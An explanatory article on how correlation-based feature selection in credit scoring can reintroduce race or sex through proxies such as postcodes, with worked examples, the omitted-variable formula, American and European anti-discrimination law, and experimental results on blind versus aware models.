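# Selecting Variables by Correlation, and Whether Removing Protected Attributes Prevents Proxy Discrimination

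## Protected attributes, proxies and the rules on using them

Proxy discrimination happens when a decision rule sorts people by race, sex or another legally restricted characteristic without using it directly, through variables that correlate with it. The standard example is the postcode. A lender that has deleted race from its records can still approve fewer Black applicants if its model gives lower scores to districts where many of them live. Banks, insurers, employers and welfare offices use statistical models to make or guide decisions, and they often choose variables simply because they correlate with the outcome being predicted. Anti-discrimination law limits which variables they may use.

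### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies online for a personal loan of $10,000. The lender takes some facts from her form (income, employer, address and school) and others, such as missed payments, from her credit file. Each variable that goes into the lender's model is called a feature.

The lender wants to know whether the applicant will repay, which nobody can observe in advance. The model therefore predicts a target, an outcome the lender has on record for earlier borrowers. Here the target is default, say falling 90 days behind within two years. In *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, a review of American lending law for computer scientists, Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) point out that default within a set period is only a stand-in for creditworthiness, which no lender can measure directly. Someone has to choose that stand-in and be ready to defend the choice.

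The training data are the lender's records of past loans, which include each borrower's features and the loan's outcome. They cover only accepted applicants, so they contain no evidence on whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A fitting procedure searches for the weights that best reproduce the defaults in those records.

A very simple model might start everyone at a 10% risk of default. A missed payment in the past year adds 20 points, five years with the same employer takes off 3, and an address in a district with many past defaults adds 4. The applicant has missed no payments, has held her job for six years and lives in such a district, so her score is 10 − 3 + 4 = 11%. The lender's cutoff is 10%, so it turns her down. She would have scored 7% and got the loan if she lived in a district without many past defaults. Real models can have hundreds of features and let them interact,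 but they also turn an application's features into a score that the lender compares with a cutoff.

### Correlation

The district probably got into the model because it correlated with default. Two variables correlate when high values of one tend to come with high values of the other, or with low ones. The usual measure runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no such tendency. Take 200 past borrowers, half of whom had missed a payment on some earlier debt:

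| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Missed none | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

For two yes-or-no variables like these, the correlation is (30 × 90 − 70 × 10) ÷ √(100 × 100 × 40 × 160) = 2,000 ÷ 8,000 = 0.25. If both rows had the same default rate, the top of the fraction would be zero. The borrowers in the upper row defaulted three times as often as those in the lower row, and a lender can make a good deal of money from that difference, even though a coefficient of 0.25 sounds low.

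A lender with several hundred candidate variables may therefore use an outcome screen, which keeps every feature whose correlation with the target exceeds a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, missed payments stay in. But the correlation coefficient doesn't show why two variables are related. Missed payments and default may both follow from a lost job. A district may be correlated with default because a factory closed there, or because of who lives there and what terms lenders offered them in the past. An outcome screen keeps the district in either case.

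### Protected attributes and their proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic that the law restricts people from using in decisions. The list varies by country and field. For American credit decisions, the eCFR, the official online code of federal regulations, lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and having exercised rights under consumer credit law. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* has nine "protected characteristics". Five resemble entries on the American list: race, sex, age, religion or belief, and marriage or civil partnership. The British list also includes disability, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, and pregnancy and maternity, but not income from public assistance.

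A proxy is a feature, or a set of features, that carries information about a protected attribute, although some scholars and regulators prefer stricter definitions. Some proxies are obvious, such as speaking Spanish as a first language, which an American bank regulator has named as a proxy for ethnicity, according to Kumar and colleagues. Others look like ordinary financial or biographical facts.

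Postcodes are correlated with race because people of different races tend to live apart. Brookings' *Neighborhood segregation persists for Black, Latino or Hispanic, and Asian Americans* reports that 54% of residents in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas were white in 2015–2019, but the average white resident lived in a neighbourhood that was 71% white. This means the average resident who was not white lived in a neighbourhood about 34% white. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between being white and the white share of one's neighbourhood, more than twice the 0.25 correlation between missed payments and default. A zip code usually covers more people than a neighbourhood in such studies, so it separates racial groups less cleanly.

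The sociologist John Logan, who has studied census data for more than five decades, concludes in Brown University's *Making sense of the census* (2021) that race, rather than income, is still the driving factor in who lives where. If he is right, two applicants with the same salary but different races will tend to have different addresses, and a model that already contains income will still gain information about race from the postcode.

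An applicant's school reflects some of the same pattern, since most children go to school near home. A college can reveal even more, as a degree from a women's college almost always means the applicant is a woman. The online lender Upstart used educational data in its model, and in 2017 it obtained a letter from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the credit-discrimination rules, promising no enforcement action. According to Kumar and colleagues, several Democratic senators objected that such data could lead to discrimination against minorities.

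Income is correlated with sex, because women on average earn less than men and more often work part-time. Pay also differs between racial groups, and wealth differs more visibly. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer (2026) reports that the gap in home ownership between Black and white Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960. Lenders routinely ask on loan forms whether applicants own their home, and the answer is correlated with race.

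The people who drafted the American rules had noticed some of these links. CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* is part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. It bars lenders from discounting income because it is from part-time work, and from using statistics on how likely a category of people is to have children. It also bars them from considering whether an applicant has a telephone listing in her own name, since a married couple's listing was usually in the husband's.

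How well a feature predicts a protected attribute depends on the attribute. In a segregated city, a person's address is a good predictor of race, but it is a poor predictor of sex almost anywhere because men and women mostly live in the same areas.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment is the American legal term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute. A lender commits it by demanding more paperwork from a minority applicant than from a similar white one, and a scoring model that added points for race would be a plain case too. According to the Federal Reserve's edition of the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, conscious intent is not necessary. A lender also may not discriminate because of the race of other residents near the property that secures the loan. A mortgage lender therefore breaks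 the rule by using a district's racial make-up as a feature, but not, on the face of it, by using the district's past default rate. The nearest European term is direct discrimination. Under section 13 of the Equality Act, A discriminates against B by treating B less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and there is a general defence of proportionality only for age. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers race and ethnic origin, has a similar test based on how another person would be treated "in a comparable situation".

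Disparate impact is an unjustified difference in results from a rule that is neutral on its face. Kumar and colleagues describe how a case proceeds. The plaintiff identifies a specific policy and shows, usually with expert statistics, that it falls disproportionately on a protected group. The lender may reply that the policy serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the lender refused a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a different model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. The plaintiff does not have to prove a motive. In the loan above, the policy would be the four points for the district. The lender would produce its default figures, and the dispute would be over whether it could have predicted default about as well without those points. Europeans call this indirect discrimination. Under their test, a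 neutral "provision, criterion or practice" that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless whoever applies it can justify it. For that justification, the British Act requires a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, and the EU directive requires means that are "appropriate and necessary". In 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, an American credit rule, and Rouzer reports that two organisations are challenging the change in court.

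### Why lenders and insurers delete the attribute

The simplest way to avoid disparate treatment is to keep the protected attribute out of the model, and American lenders are largely required to do so. Under the official commentary, age is the only protected attribute that may be a variable in a credit scoring system, and it may not count against an applicant aged 62 or over.

Lenders often do not have data on applicants' race or sex, because Regulation B generally forbids creditors to ask. Mortgages are the main exception. A 1975 law requires mortgage lenders to collect and report both. Congress passed it in response to redlining, which meant refusing to lend in certain districts because people of colour lived there. Other lenders may ask in order to test themselves for discrimination, provided that answering is voluntary, but Kumar and colleagues note that very few do. One suggested reason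 is fear that the answers would help someone sue them. A lender that does not know its applicants' race cannot easily check whether its model turns down some racial groups more often than others.

EU law used to let member states permit different insurance premiums for men and women where sound actuarial data supported the difference. In March 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down that permission in the *Test-Achats* case, with effect from 21 December 2012. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) explain what insurers may still do. They may collect a customer's sex and use it to set reserves or monitor the overall mix of their customers, as long as it doesn't affect what an individual pays. They may also use factors that correlate with sex if these are "true risk factors in their own right". In motor insurance, for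 example, they may use the size of the car's engine, even though men on average drive more powerful cars, but not the size or weight of the driver.

Deleting the protected attribute is also easy, and an auditor can confirm it by reading the list of inputs. A model that does not receive the attribute is called blind, and one that does is called aware. Computer scientists call the blind approach "fairness through unawareness". The Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)* describes it as the most basic fairness intervention, useful for showing regulators what a model leaves out. It also warns that education, postcode and previous employment may still correlate strongly with the missing attribute.

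The woman with the score of 11% applied to a lender whose model did not use race. The lender had no record of her race, but it refused her the loan because of her district. If district is correlated with race, decisions can still depend on race after it is removed from the model.

There are four main views on how lenders should handle protected attributes and their proxies. Some people think leaving the attribute out is enough, since a lender that applies one standard to everyone treats nobody differently because of race or sex. Others would also remove or adjust the proxies, so that the model cannot use postcode, for example, as a substitute for race. A third group would give the model the protected attribute, at least during training, so that other features no longer have to substitute for it. A fourth group would worry less about the inputs and judge the lender by who gets loans, who repays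 them, and whether another model would have worked with a smaller gap between groups.

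## How selecting variables by correlation brings a protected attribute back

All four views concern the same mechanism, which begins when the lender chooses variables, before anyone fits a model. Suppose the lender has 300 candidate features on file for each past borrower and has deleted race. With an outcome screen, it builds a scoring model in three steps. First, an analyst separately computes each feature's correlation with default. Next, she keeps the features whose correlation, ignoring its sign, exceeds the threshold, say 0.05. Finally, she fits the model to the remaining features, which gives each one a weight.

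Scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, has ready-made variants of this method. SelectKBest keeps a fixed number of the top-scoring features, SelectPercentile keeps a fixed percentage of them (10% by default), and SelectFpr keeps every feature whose link with the target passes a significance test.

The main advantage of selecting variables by correlation is that it takes little work. Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2023) note in *A Statistical Approach to Detect Sensitive Features in a Group Fairness Setting* that correlation is easy to calculate, and the analyst doesn't have to train anything. A model with 30 features is also easier to explain to a regulator than one with 300. But correlation only picks up straight-line relationships. If default is common among the youngest and oldest borrowers and rare in between, age can have a correlation of zero with default and still predict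 it well. Mutual information, a more general measure of dependence, would catch this, but it requires estimating the variables' full probability distributions, which Pelegrina and colleagues consider impractical in most cases.

Screens like this are called filters. The other two families of selection method are wrappers and embedded methods. A wrapper fits a model on one subset of the features, measures how well it predicts, tries another subset, and keeps the best. It judges features in combination, so it can discard one that duplicates another, but 300 features have too many subsets to try them all. An embedded method selects features while fitting the model. Lasso regression, for example, penalises large weights in a way that sets many weights to exactly zero, which drops those features.

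These differences would matter if race were among the candidates, because a wrapper or a lasso would tend to drop a postcode that didn't improve predictions once race was included, while a filter would keep both. With race deleted, the postcode improves the predictions, so all three methods tend to keep it. *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) notes more generally that selection methods ignoring discrimination will choose a more predictive feature even where another would be better for society.

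### A postcode with no effect of its own

Suppose a city with an east side and a west side has 1,000 past borrowers, half in group A and half in group B. On both sides of the city, 32% of group A borrowers and 8% of group B borrowers defaulted. The difference could be due to job losses or worse loan terms, but the cause doesn't affect the arithmetic.

| | East | West | Whole city |
|---|---|---|---|
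| Group A borrowers | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Group A defaults | 128 | 32 | 160 |
| Group B borrowers | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Group B defaults | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Default rate, both groups | 27.2% | 12.8% | 20% |

Living in the east has a correlation of 0.6 with belonging to group A, about what the Brookings data imply for race and neighbourhood in large American cities. Belonging to group A has a correlation of 0.3 with default. Within each group, living in the east is unrelated to default.

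Postcode still correlates with default across the whole city, because most people in the east belong to the group that defaulted more. When two variables are related only through a third, their correlation is the product of their correlations with the third, here 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. This follows from the formula for partial correlation, which measures the correlation between two variables with a third held fixed. Its numerator is the correlation between postcode and default minus the product of their correlations with group membership. If the partial correlation is zero, the correlation between postcode and default must equal that product.

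The postcode easily passes a threshold of 0.05, as would any feature of this kind whose correlation with membership exceeds 0.05 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.17. A threshold of 0.2 would have removed the postcode, but also every genuine predictor with a correlation below 0.2, and missed payments had a correlation of only 0.25 in the earlier example.

Now suppose the postcode is the only feature left. The model predicts a 27.2% risk for everyone in the east and 12.8% for everyone in the west. The average prediction is 24.3% for group A and 15.7% for group B. A group B borrower in the east gets a score of 27.2% instead of 8%, the default rate for people like her, and a group A borrower in the west gets 12.8% instead of 32%. If the lender refuses anyone above 20%, it turns down 80% of group A and 20% of group B. An ordinary check of predicted against actual defaults in each district would find nothing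 wrong, since 27.2% of borrowers in the east really did default.

### The omitted-variable formula

Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias, and they usually worry about it when estimating the effect of a treatment. As *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) explains, if an analysis leaves out a factor that affects the outcome and correlates with the treatment, the estimated effect of the treatment includes part of that factor's effect. A lender creates the same situation when it deliberately removes race from its data.

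The size of the bias takes a few lines to derive. Let y be the target, x a feature that stays in the model, and s group membership, with 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Suppose the true relationship is

y = b₀ + b₁x + βs + e

Here b₁ is the effect of the feature, β is the difference that membership makes once x is fixed, and e is noise unrelated to x or s. The analyst has no s, so she fits y on x alone. Ordinary least squares, the standard fitting method, then gives x a slope of Cov(x, y) ÷ Var(x), the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of x. Putting the true relationship in place of y gives

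Cov(x, y) = b₁Var(x) + βCov(x, s)

because the constant and the noise contribute nothing. Dividing by Var(x) gives

fitted slope = b₁ + β × Cov(x, s) ÷ Var(x)

The final fraction is the slope from a regression that predicts membership from x. In the city above, it is 0.6, because 80% of borrowers in the east and 20% in the west belong to group A. The postcode has no effect of its own, so b₁ is zero, and β is 24 percentage points. The fitted slope is therefore 24 × 0.6 = 14.4 points, which is the difference between 27.2% and 12.8%.

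The extra term disappears if β is zero or if x and s are uncorrelated. Žliobaitė (2017) points out in *Fairness-aware machine learning* that more data doesn't remove it. She illustrates the formula with ten invented workers whose monthly pay is 1,000 plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. The immigrants have less education on average. A regression of pay on education alone gives 602 plus 128 per year. The additional 28 per year is part of the immigrant penalty, which the model now applies to people with little education. A native worker with one year of education earned 1,100, but the model recommends about 730.

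Žliobaitė concludes that removing the sensitive variable is likely to amplify discrimination, but whether it does depends on what the resulting model is compared with. The natives in her table earn 760 more than the immigrants on average, and 260 of that comes from their extra 2.6 years of education. Under the model without ethnicity, the average difference is about 333, which is less than half the original gap but 73 more than education accounts for. Removing ethnicity is therefore better than reproducing the original salaries, but worse than basing salary differences only on education. She proposes including ethnicity when fitting the model, then replacing its term with the same constant for everyone.

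*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) discusses a diagnostic that also follows from the formula. An analyst fits the model with and without the protected attribute and compares the feature's weight. If the weight hardly changes, the model is using the feature for some reason other than as a proxy for that attribute. Removing membership raises the postcode's weight from 0 to 14.4 points, so the postcode is purely a stand-in, but it raises education's weight from 100 to 128, so education is mostly a predictor in its own right. An earlier report by the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, described included variables as acting "in whole or in part" as proxies for excluded ones.

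Comparing a model's weights with and without race is less reliable for penalised models. If two features carry nearly the same information, ridge regression, which shrinks large weights, can split the effect equally between them. A lasso may give one of them a weight of zero, and a small change in the data can switch which one. If a weight changes when race is removed, the change may therefore be due to the penalty as much as to race.

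### How much of the group effect returns

When the lender keeps several features, the R-squared of a regression that predicts group membership from them measures how much of the group effect gets back into the model. R-squared is the share of the variation in membership that the features account for, from 0 to 1. With a single feature, it is the squared correlation, so the postcode's R-squared is 0.6² = 0.36.

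To see why, let ŝ be the best linear prediction of membership from the kept features. When the analyst leaves s out, least squares in effect replaces s with ŝ, so the term βs becomes βŝ. This term creates an average score gap equal to β times the difference between the groups' average ŝ. Because s is either 0 or 1, that difference equals Cov(ŝ, s) ÷ Var(s). The least-squares prediction error is uncorrelated with ŝ, so Cov(ŝ, s) equals Var(ŝ). The difference is therefore Var(ŝ) ÷ Var(s), which is the definition of R-squared.

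In the city, the average ŝ is 0.68 for group A and 0.32 for group B, a difference of 0.36. Multiplying this difference by the 24-point group effect gives 8.6 points, the gap between the average predictions of 24.3% and 15.7%. So 36% of the group effect has returned. In Žliobaitė's example, the R-squared is about 0.146, and 73 of the 500 penalty, or 14.6%, came back through education.

Weak proxies can add up, so a lender can't judge the danger from its strongest proxy alone. Suppose it has ten features, uncorrelated with one another, each of which correlates only 0.2 with membership and has no other link to default. Each correlates 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 with default and just passes the screen. Together they predict membership with an R-squared of 10 × 0.2² = 0.4, so they bring back more of the group effect than the postcode did. A proxy screen that dropped every feature with a correlation above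 0.3 with membership would remove the postcode and keep all ten.

The rule is exact for linear models and average scores. It doesn't apply directly to decisions, because a cutoff can turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in refusals. In the city, a lender that used group membership and refused anyone scoring above 20% would reject all of group A and none of group B. If the lender used the postcode alone, the gap in refusal rates would be 60 points, so 60% of the original gap remains rather than 36%.

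Models that combine features non-linearly can also recover more of a protected attribute than a linear R-squared indicates. *Distill-and-Compare* (2017), which presents a method for auditing models whose workings are hidden, argues that removing race would prevent racial bias if race were uncorrelated with every other feature and every combination of features. Otherwise the bias spreads across the correlated features, where auditors find it harder to detect or correct than a single weight on race.

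The amount that returns also depends on β. If membership makes no difference to the target, even a perfect proxy brings nothing back. Pelegrina and colleagues found something similar in four datasets, on American incomes, reoffending, law school and Taiwanese credit defaults. They scored each feature by how strongly the target depended on it. Features with higher scores tended to produce larger gaps between the groups they defined, but several attributes that researchers usually treat as sensitive did not produce unequal results.

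β can also come from faulty records. Arrest data, for instance, can overstate crime in poorer neighbourhoods if the police concentrate on them. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, tested the effect of such errors on seven datasets. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones in the training data, varied the strength of the proxies, and measured the results on records they had left alone. In other runs they removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data. They concluded that missing members mattered less than researchers usually assume, and that proxies combined with faulty outcomes could be far more serious. The linear formula gives one reason. The returned gap is β times R-squared, so false defaults in one group's records do most damage when the other features identify that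 group well.

### Features that matter only to a minority

An outcome screen can also harm a minority by discarding features that would have helped its members. Suppose 10% of applicants are recent immigrants with no domestic credit history. Paying rent on time has a correlation of 0.4 with repaying a loan among these immigrants, and no correlation among the other 90%, who have long credit files. If both variables have the same mean and variance in the two groups, the correlation across all applicants is the weighted average, 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.04. A screen with a threshold of 0.05 therefore drops rent payments.

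For the immigrants, this feature predicted repayment better than missed payments did in the earlier example, where the correlation was 0.25. The screen would have kept it if immigrants had made up more than 12.5% of applicants. If a group makes up less than 5% of applicants, no feature of this kind can pass the screen, even one that predicts repayment perfectly within the group.

Without the rent records, the model is less able to distinguish reliable payers in the minority from unreliable ones. If the model still uses postcode, an immigrant who has never missed a rent payment can receive a poor score because her neighbours defaulted.

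Lowering the threshold solves only part of this problem. A simple linear model has a single weight for rent payments, fitted mostly to the 90% for whom they don't matter, so the weight would be about a tenth of what suits the immigrants. The model would need to weight rent differently for them, either by using group membership or by combining rent with something that identifies the group, such as the absence of a credit file. Wrappers and embedded methods can find such combinations, but they normally aim for overall accuracy, and a large improvement for 10% of applicants is a small improvement overall. Žliobaitė suspects that this is a general cause of discrimination by algorithms, since maximising overall performance ignores who bears the remaining errors.

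### Whether a larger set of features is fairer

Adding features can widen or narrow the gap that returns, so a lender can't decide from the arithmetic alone whether to keep more features or fewer. Added features can't lower the R-squared for predicting group membership in the training data, so a larger share of the group effect can return. But the group effect itself, β, may shrink, because it is the difference that remains once the other features are fixed. If group A defaults more because its members have less secure jobs, then including job security reduces β. Suppose an addition raises R-squared from 0.36 to 0.5 and cuts β from 24 points to 10. The returned gap then falls from 8.6 points to 5. Some added features may also be useful mainly to a minority.

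In the best-known experiments, Zhang and Harman (2021), in *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness*, found that extending the feature set improved fairness by 38% on average and also improved accuracy. More training data did not improve fairness, and could reduce it when the feature set was insufficient. That fits the omitted-variable formula, in which a larger sample does not change the bias. However, a lender can't tell from this average whether the next feature it adds will be a useful measure of job security or another proxy like the postcode.

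In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) reached a similar conclusion from 37 real modelling pipelines on five datasets. They removed one preparation step at a time and checked whose predictions changed. Selecting a subset of features often increased unfairness. The effect depended on the selection method, and SelectFpr did the least harm.

In one of their own cases, however, selecting variables helped bring the results for men and women closer together. In a pipeline for German credit data, the selection step, SelectKBest, did this by changing the prediction from good to bad credit for 1.1% of the women and 3.6% of the men. Women were 11.7 percentage points less likely than men to be rated good risks when the pipeline had neither this step nor another that compressed the features, and half a point more likely when it had both.

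Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, tested the three scikit-learn screens on six datasets and measured the gap in equal opportunity. In lending, this gap is the difference between groups in how often the model rates people who would repay as good risks. The table gives the change in the gap in percentage points, where a positive number means the gap widened. The final column gives the effect of deleting the protected attribute.

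| Dataset (protected attribute) | Records | SelectKBest | SelectFpr | SelectPercentile | Attribute deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (sex) | 48,842 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −9 |
| COMPAS reoffending (race) | 7,214 | +5 | +4 | +4 | −5 |
| Bank marketing (age) | 45,211 | +3 | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| Law school (sex) | 21,791 | +2 | +2 | +2 | −3 |
| Student results (sex) | 1,044 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Heart disease (sex) | 297 | +4 | 0 | +4 | +5 |

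SelectKBest and SelectPercentile each widened the gap on four of the six datasets. This supports Zhang and Harman, but the gap grew by no more than 5 points. SelectFpr changed the gap on only two datasets. Deleting the protected attribute narrowed it on five, which is consistent with the R-squared rule that proxies normally restore only part of a group effect. The exception was the heart data, which has only 297 records, so a few patients could account for much of the change.

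Monjezi and colleagues then tested whether these results would hold on slightly different data. They estimated which variables in each dataset influenced which others, and generated artificial datasets from the possible patterns of influence. In the income data, their method could not determine whether gender influenced occupation or occupation influenced gender. When gender influenced occupation, leaving out working hours and marital status widened the gap by 15 points. When the influence was reversed, every omission they tried narrowed the gap, by up to 13 points. They were searching for pairs of datasets that gave opposite results, so these figures show how much the effect can vary, but not how often it varies that much. An outcome screen uses only correlations, which are the same in both cases, so an analyst could not use it to find out which case applied.

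Other recent work gives less support to adding features. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) used a language model to make predictions from tables and summaries of case notes. The gaps between groups were about as small with only the table's most important feature as with up to ten more, and in some cases slightly smaller. *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* (2026) studied software that automatically searches for a good modelling pipeline. When the search aimed at fairness as well as performance, its final pipelines more often dropped both records and features. Features that widened the gap counted against a pipeline in that search, whereas screening features by their correlation with the outcome doesn't measure the gap.

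*Fair Feature Subset Selection using Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (2022) also chose features for accuracy and fairness together, by repeatedly combining and altering the most successful subsets. The joint search is meant to remove the features most likely to be associated with bias in the data. But a small gap between groups doesn't prove that such a search has worked. About 70% of the borrowers in the German credit data were good risks, so a model that approved every applicant would be right about 70% of the time and approve men and women at the same rate.

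## The case for leaving protected attributes out

Deleting the protected attribute narrowed the gap between groups on five of the six datasets that Monjezi and colleagues tested, even though the proxies stayed in. Supporters of blind models can cite results like these, but they mainly object to the direct use of race or sex, which deletion ends. A model that doesn't use sex as an input gives a man and a woman the same score if their other inputs are the same.

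Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, rejects blindness to protected attributes as a general strategy but explains its appeal with the example of a young woman applying for a senior job. Suppose women leave such careers earlier than men on average, often for family reasons. An employer hesitates to hire her because of this, though she has never thought of leaving. "Don't judge me by my group!" she might reply. The employer could add her age, education and work record to its model, but even if all of these counted in her favour, being a woman would still count against her.

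One objection to leaving protected attributes out is that every statistical model judges people by groups, including one that marks down loan applicants with more than two credit cards. Supporters of this approach therefore need a reason to single out race and sex. They can point out that people don't choose either, that employers and lenders have long used both to exclude people, and that neither seems to directly affect how well someone works or repays a loan. These reasons fit some protected attributes better than others. People can change their religion, for example, and a disability can affect some kinds of work.

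The law on disparate treatment follows much the same principle. An American lender can't justify using sex in its scoring model by showing that it improves predictions, because the rules allow no protected attribute except age in a credit score. European insurers could justify using sex this way until the *Test-Achats* ruling. If the 2026 removal of disparate impact from Regulation B survives the court challenge, disparate treatment will be the main discrimination test left in that rule. A model that leaves out protected attributes will then be hard to fault under that test, unless the lender chose proxies on purpose.

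An auditor can also check whether a model uses race more easily than measure the gap in approvals between racial groups, because the check requires only the list of inputs, not records of applicants' race. A lender can commit to leaving race out before it builds a model, and can keep that commitment each month when it retrains the model, whereas the approval gap may change each time.

Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, dispute two common objections to leaving protected attributes out: that it makes predictions less accurate, and that an accurate model only reflects differences that already exist.

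### How a calibrated model can widen a gap

A model is calibrated if its predicted chances match actual rates, so that 10% of people given a 10% chance have the outcome. When this holds within each group, each group's average prediction equals its actual rate. Decisions may still differ between groups by much more or much less than outcomes do.

Höltgen and Oliver's toy example shows why this doesn't follow. It has four types of people in equal numbers. Suppose the outcome is loan repayment, and the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 50%. Each of three models groups some types together and predicts the group's average repayment rate for everyone in it.

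| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of repaying | 40% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 50% |
| Model 1 (lumps types 1, 2 and 3) | 45% | 45% | 45% | 70% | 25% |
| Model 2 (lumps 1 with 3, and 2 with 4) | 47.5% | 55% | 47.5% | 55% | 50% |
| Model 3 (lumps everyone) | 51.25% | 51.25% | 51.25% | 51.25% | 100% |

All three models are calibrated. For example, of the people to whom Model 1 gives a 45% chance of repaying, 45% repay. Calibration gives the models the same average prediction, 51.25%, but it doesn't determine how many people fall on each side of the cutoff, and the models approve a quarter, half and all of the applicants. Model 2 approves as many people as a lender who knew the true chances would, but it approves type 2 instead of type 3.

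An approval cutoff can also turn a small difference between groups into a large one. Suppose a calibrated model gives everyone either a 40% or a 60% chance of repaying. In group A, 30 people out of 100 get the higher score, and in group B 70 do. The repayment rates are then 46% and 54%, a gap of 8 points. If the lender approves only people with the higher score, it approves 30% of group A and 70% of group B, a gap of 40 points.

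Höltgen and Oliver prove that the gap in decisions is at least as large as the gap in outcomes when the favoured group has a larger share of its members than the other group at every score above the cutoff, and a smaller share at every score below it. In the example, group B has 40 more people per hundred above the cutoff than group A, which adds 40 points to the approval gap but only 40 × 0.6 = 24 points to the gap in average predictions. Group A's 40 extra people below the cutoff reduce the gap in average predictions by 40 × 0.4 = 16 points, to 8.

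In the two-district city, a 24-point gap in default rates became a 100-point gap in refusals when the lender used group membership.

### Why logistic regression is prone to this

Logistic regression is a common method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. It adds up the weighted features to get a number z, then converts z into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). If sex is one of the features, the model adds the same amount to z for every man. This changes his probability a lot if it would otherwise be near 50%, but only a little if it would be near 0% or 100%.

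Suppose a man has a predicted chance of 95%, and a woman with the same other features has 90%. Their z values are 2.94 and 2.20, a difference of about 0.75. If a woman's predicted chance is 50%, her z is 0, and a man with the same other features has z = 0.75, or a chance of 68%. The same difference in z therefore produces a gap of 5 percentage points near the top of the scale and 18 points at the 50% cutoff. Any man who scores between 50% and 68% is accepted, while a woman with the same other features is turned down.

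The difference between men and women at the cutoff may not be real, because the single weight for sex is fitted to the data as a whole. Höltgen and Oliver demonstrated this with census records from New York, using education and sex to predict whether people earned at least $50,000. The model that included sex required an associate's degree, usually a two-year qualification, from men and a master's degree from women. Near the cutoff, it overestimated men's chances and underestimated women's.

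| Model | Men predicted to earn $50,000 | Women predicted to earn $50,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with sex | 47.7% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
| Logistic regression without sex | 38.9% | 44.9% | 69.9% |
| Boosted trees with sex | 38.9% | 21.2% | 70.3% |

Removing sex from the model changed the gap from 26.5 points in men's favour to 6 points in women's, because more of the women had advanced degrees. Accuracy fell by 0.1 points. The model without sex slightly overestimated women's chances at the cutoff, which matters if predictions should match each group's actual earnings. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, can fit a different effect of sex at each level of education, but they still produced a gap of 17.7 points. The rigid form of logistic regression therefore accounts for only part of the problem.

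### Why accuracy barely changes

Removing sex mostly changes decisions about people near the cutoff, where approving and refusing are almost equally likely to be right. If an applicant has a 55% chance of repaying, approving her is right 55% of the time and refusing her 45%. In the toy example, Model 1 differs from the best possible decisions only on type 3, which is a quarter of applicants, and accuracy falls only from 61.25% to 58.75%.

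Höltgen and Oliver show that if everyone's true chance of the outcome is at least c away from 50%, a model whose accuracy is within ε of the best possible can differ from the best model on at most ε ÷ 2c of its decisions. If c is 5 percentage points and ε is 1 point, the limit is 10% of decisions, which could move the approval gap between two equal-sized groups by up to 20 points.

Many models can be about equally accurate and still produce different decisions for particular people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. A blind model with a smaller gap might therefore serve as the less discriminatory alternative in a disparate impact case. But deleting an attribute could widen or narrow the gap, and the formula only shows how much the gap could change.

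### Results on larger datasets

Höltgen and Oliver tested whether removing the protected attribute usually widens or narrows the gap. They trained logistic regression and boosted trees with and without the attribute on two American census datasets and one dataset of Swiss job seekers.

| Data | Outcome predicted | Protected attribute | Records | Gap in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, income | Income of at least $50,000 | Sex | 1,664,500 | 15 points |
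| Census, income | Income of at least $50,000 | Race | 1,445,699 | 14 points |
| Census, employment | Being employed | Sex | 3,236,107 | 6 points |
| Census, employment | Being employed | Race | 2,796,670 | 6 points |
| Swiss job seekers | Six months' work in two years | Sex | 69,372 | 4 points |
| Swiss job seekers | Six months' work in two years | Citizenship | 69,372 | 17 points |

Dropping the attribute never lowered a model's accuracy by as much as 1%, and sometimes raised it. The gap in decisions shrank by between 15% and 80%. On the census data, the choice of method affected accuracy far more than including the attribute did. With sex included, boosted trees predicted income correctly 82.1% of the time, compared with 77.4% for logistic regression.

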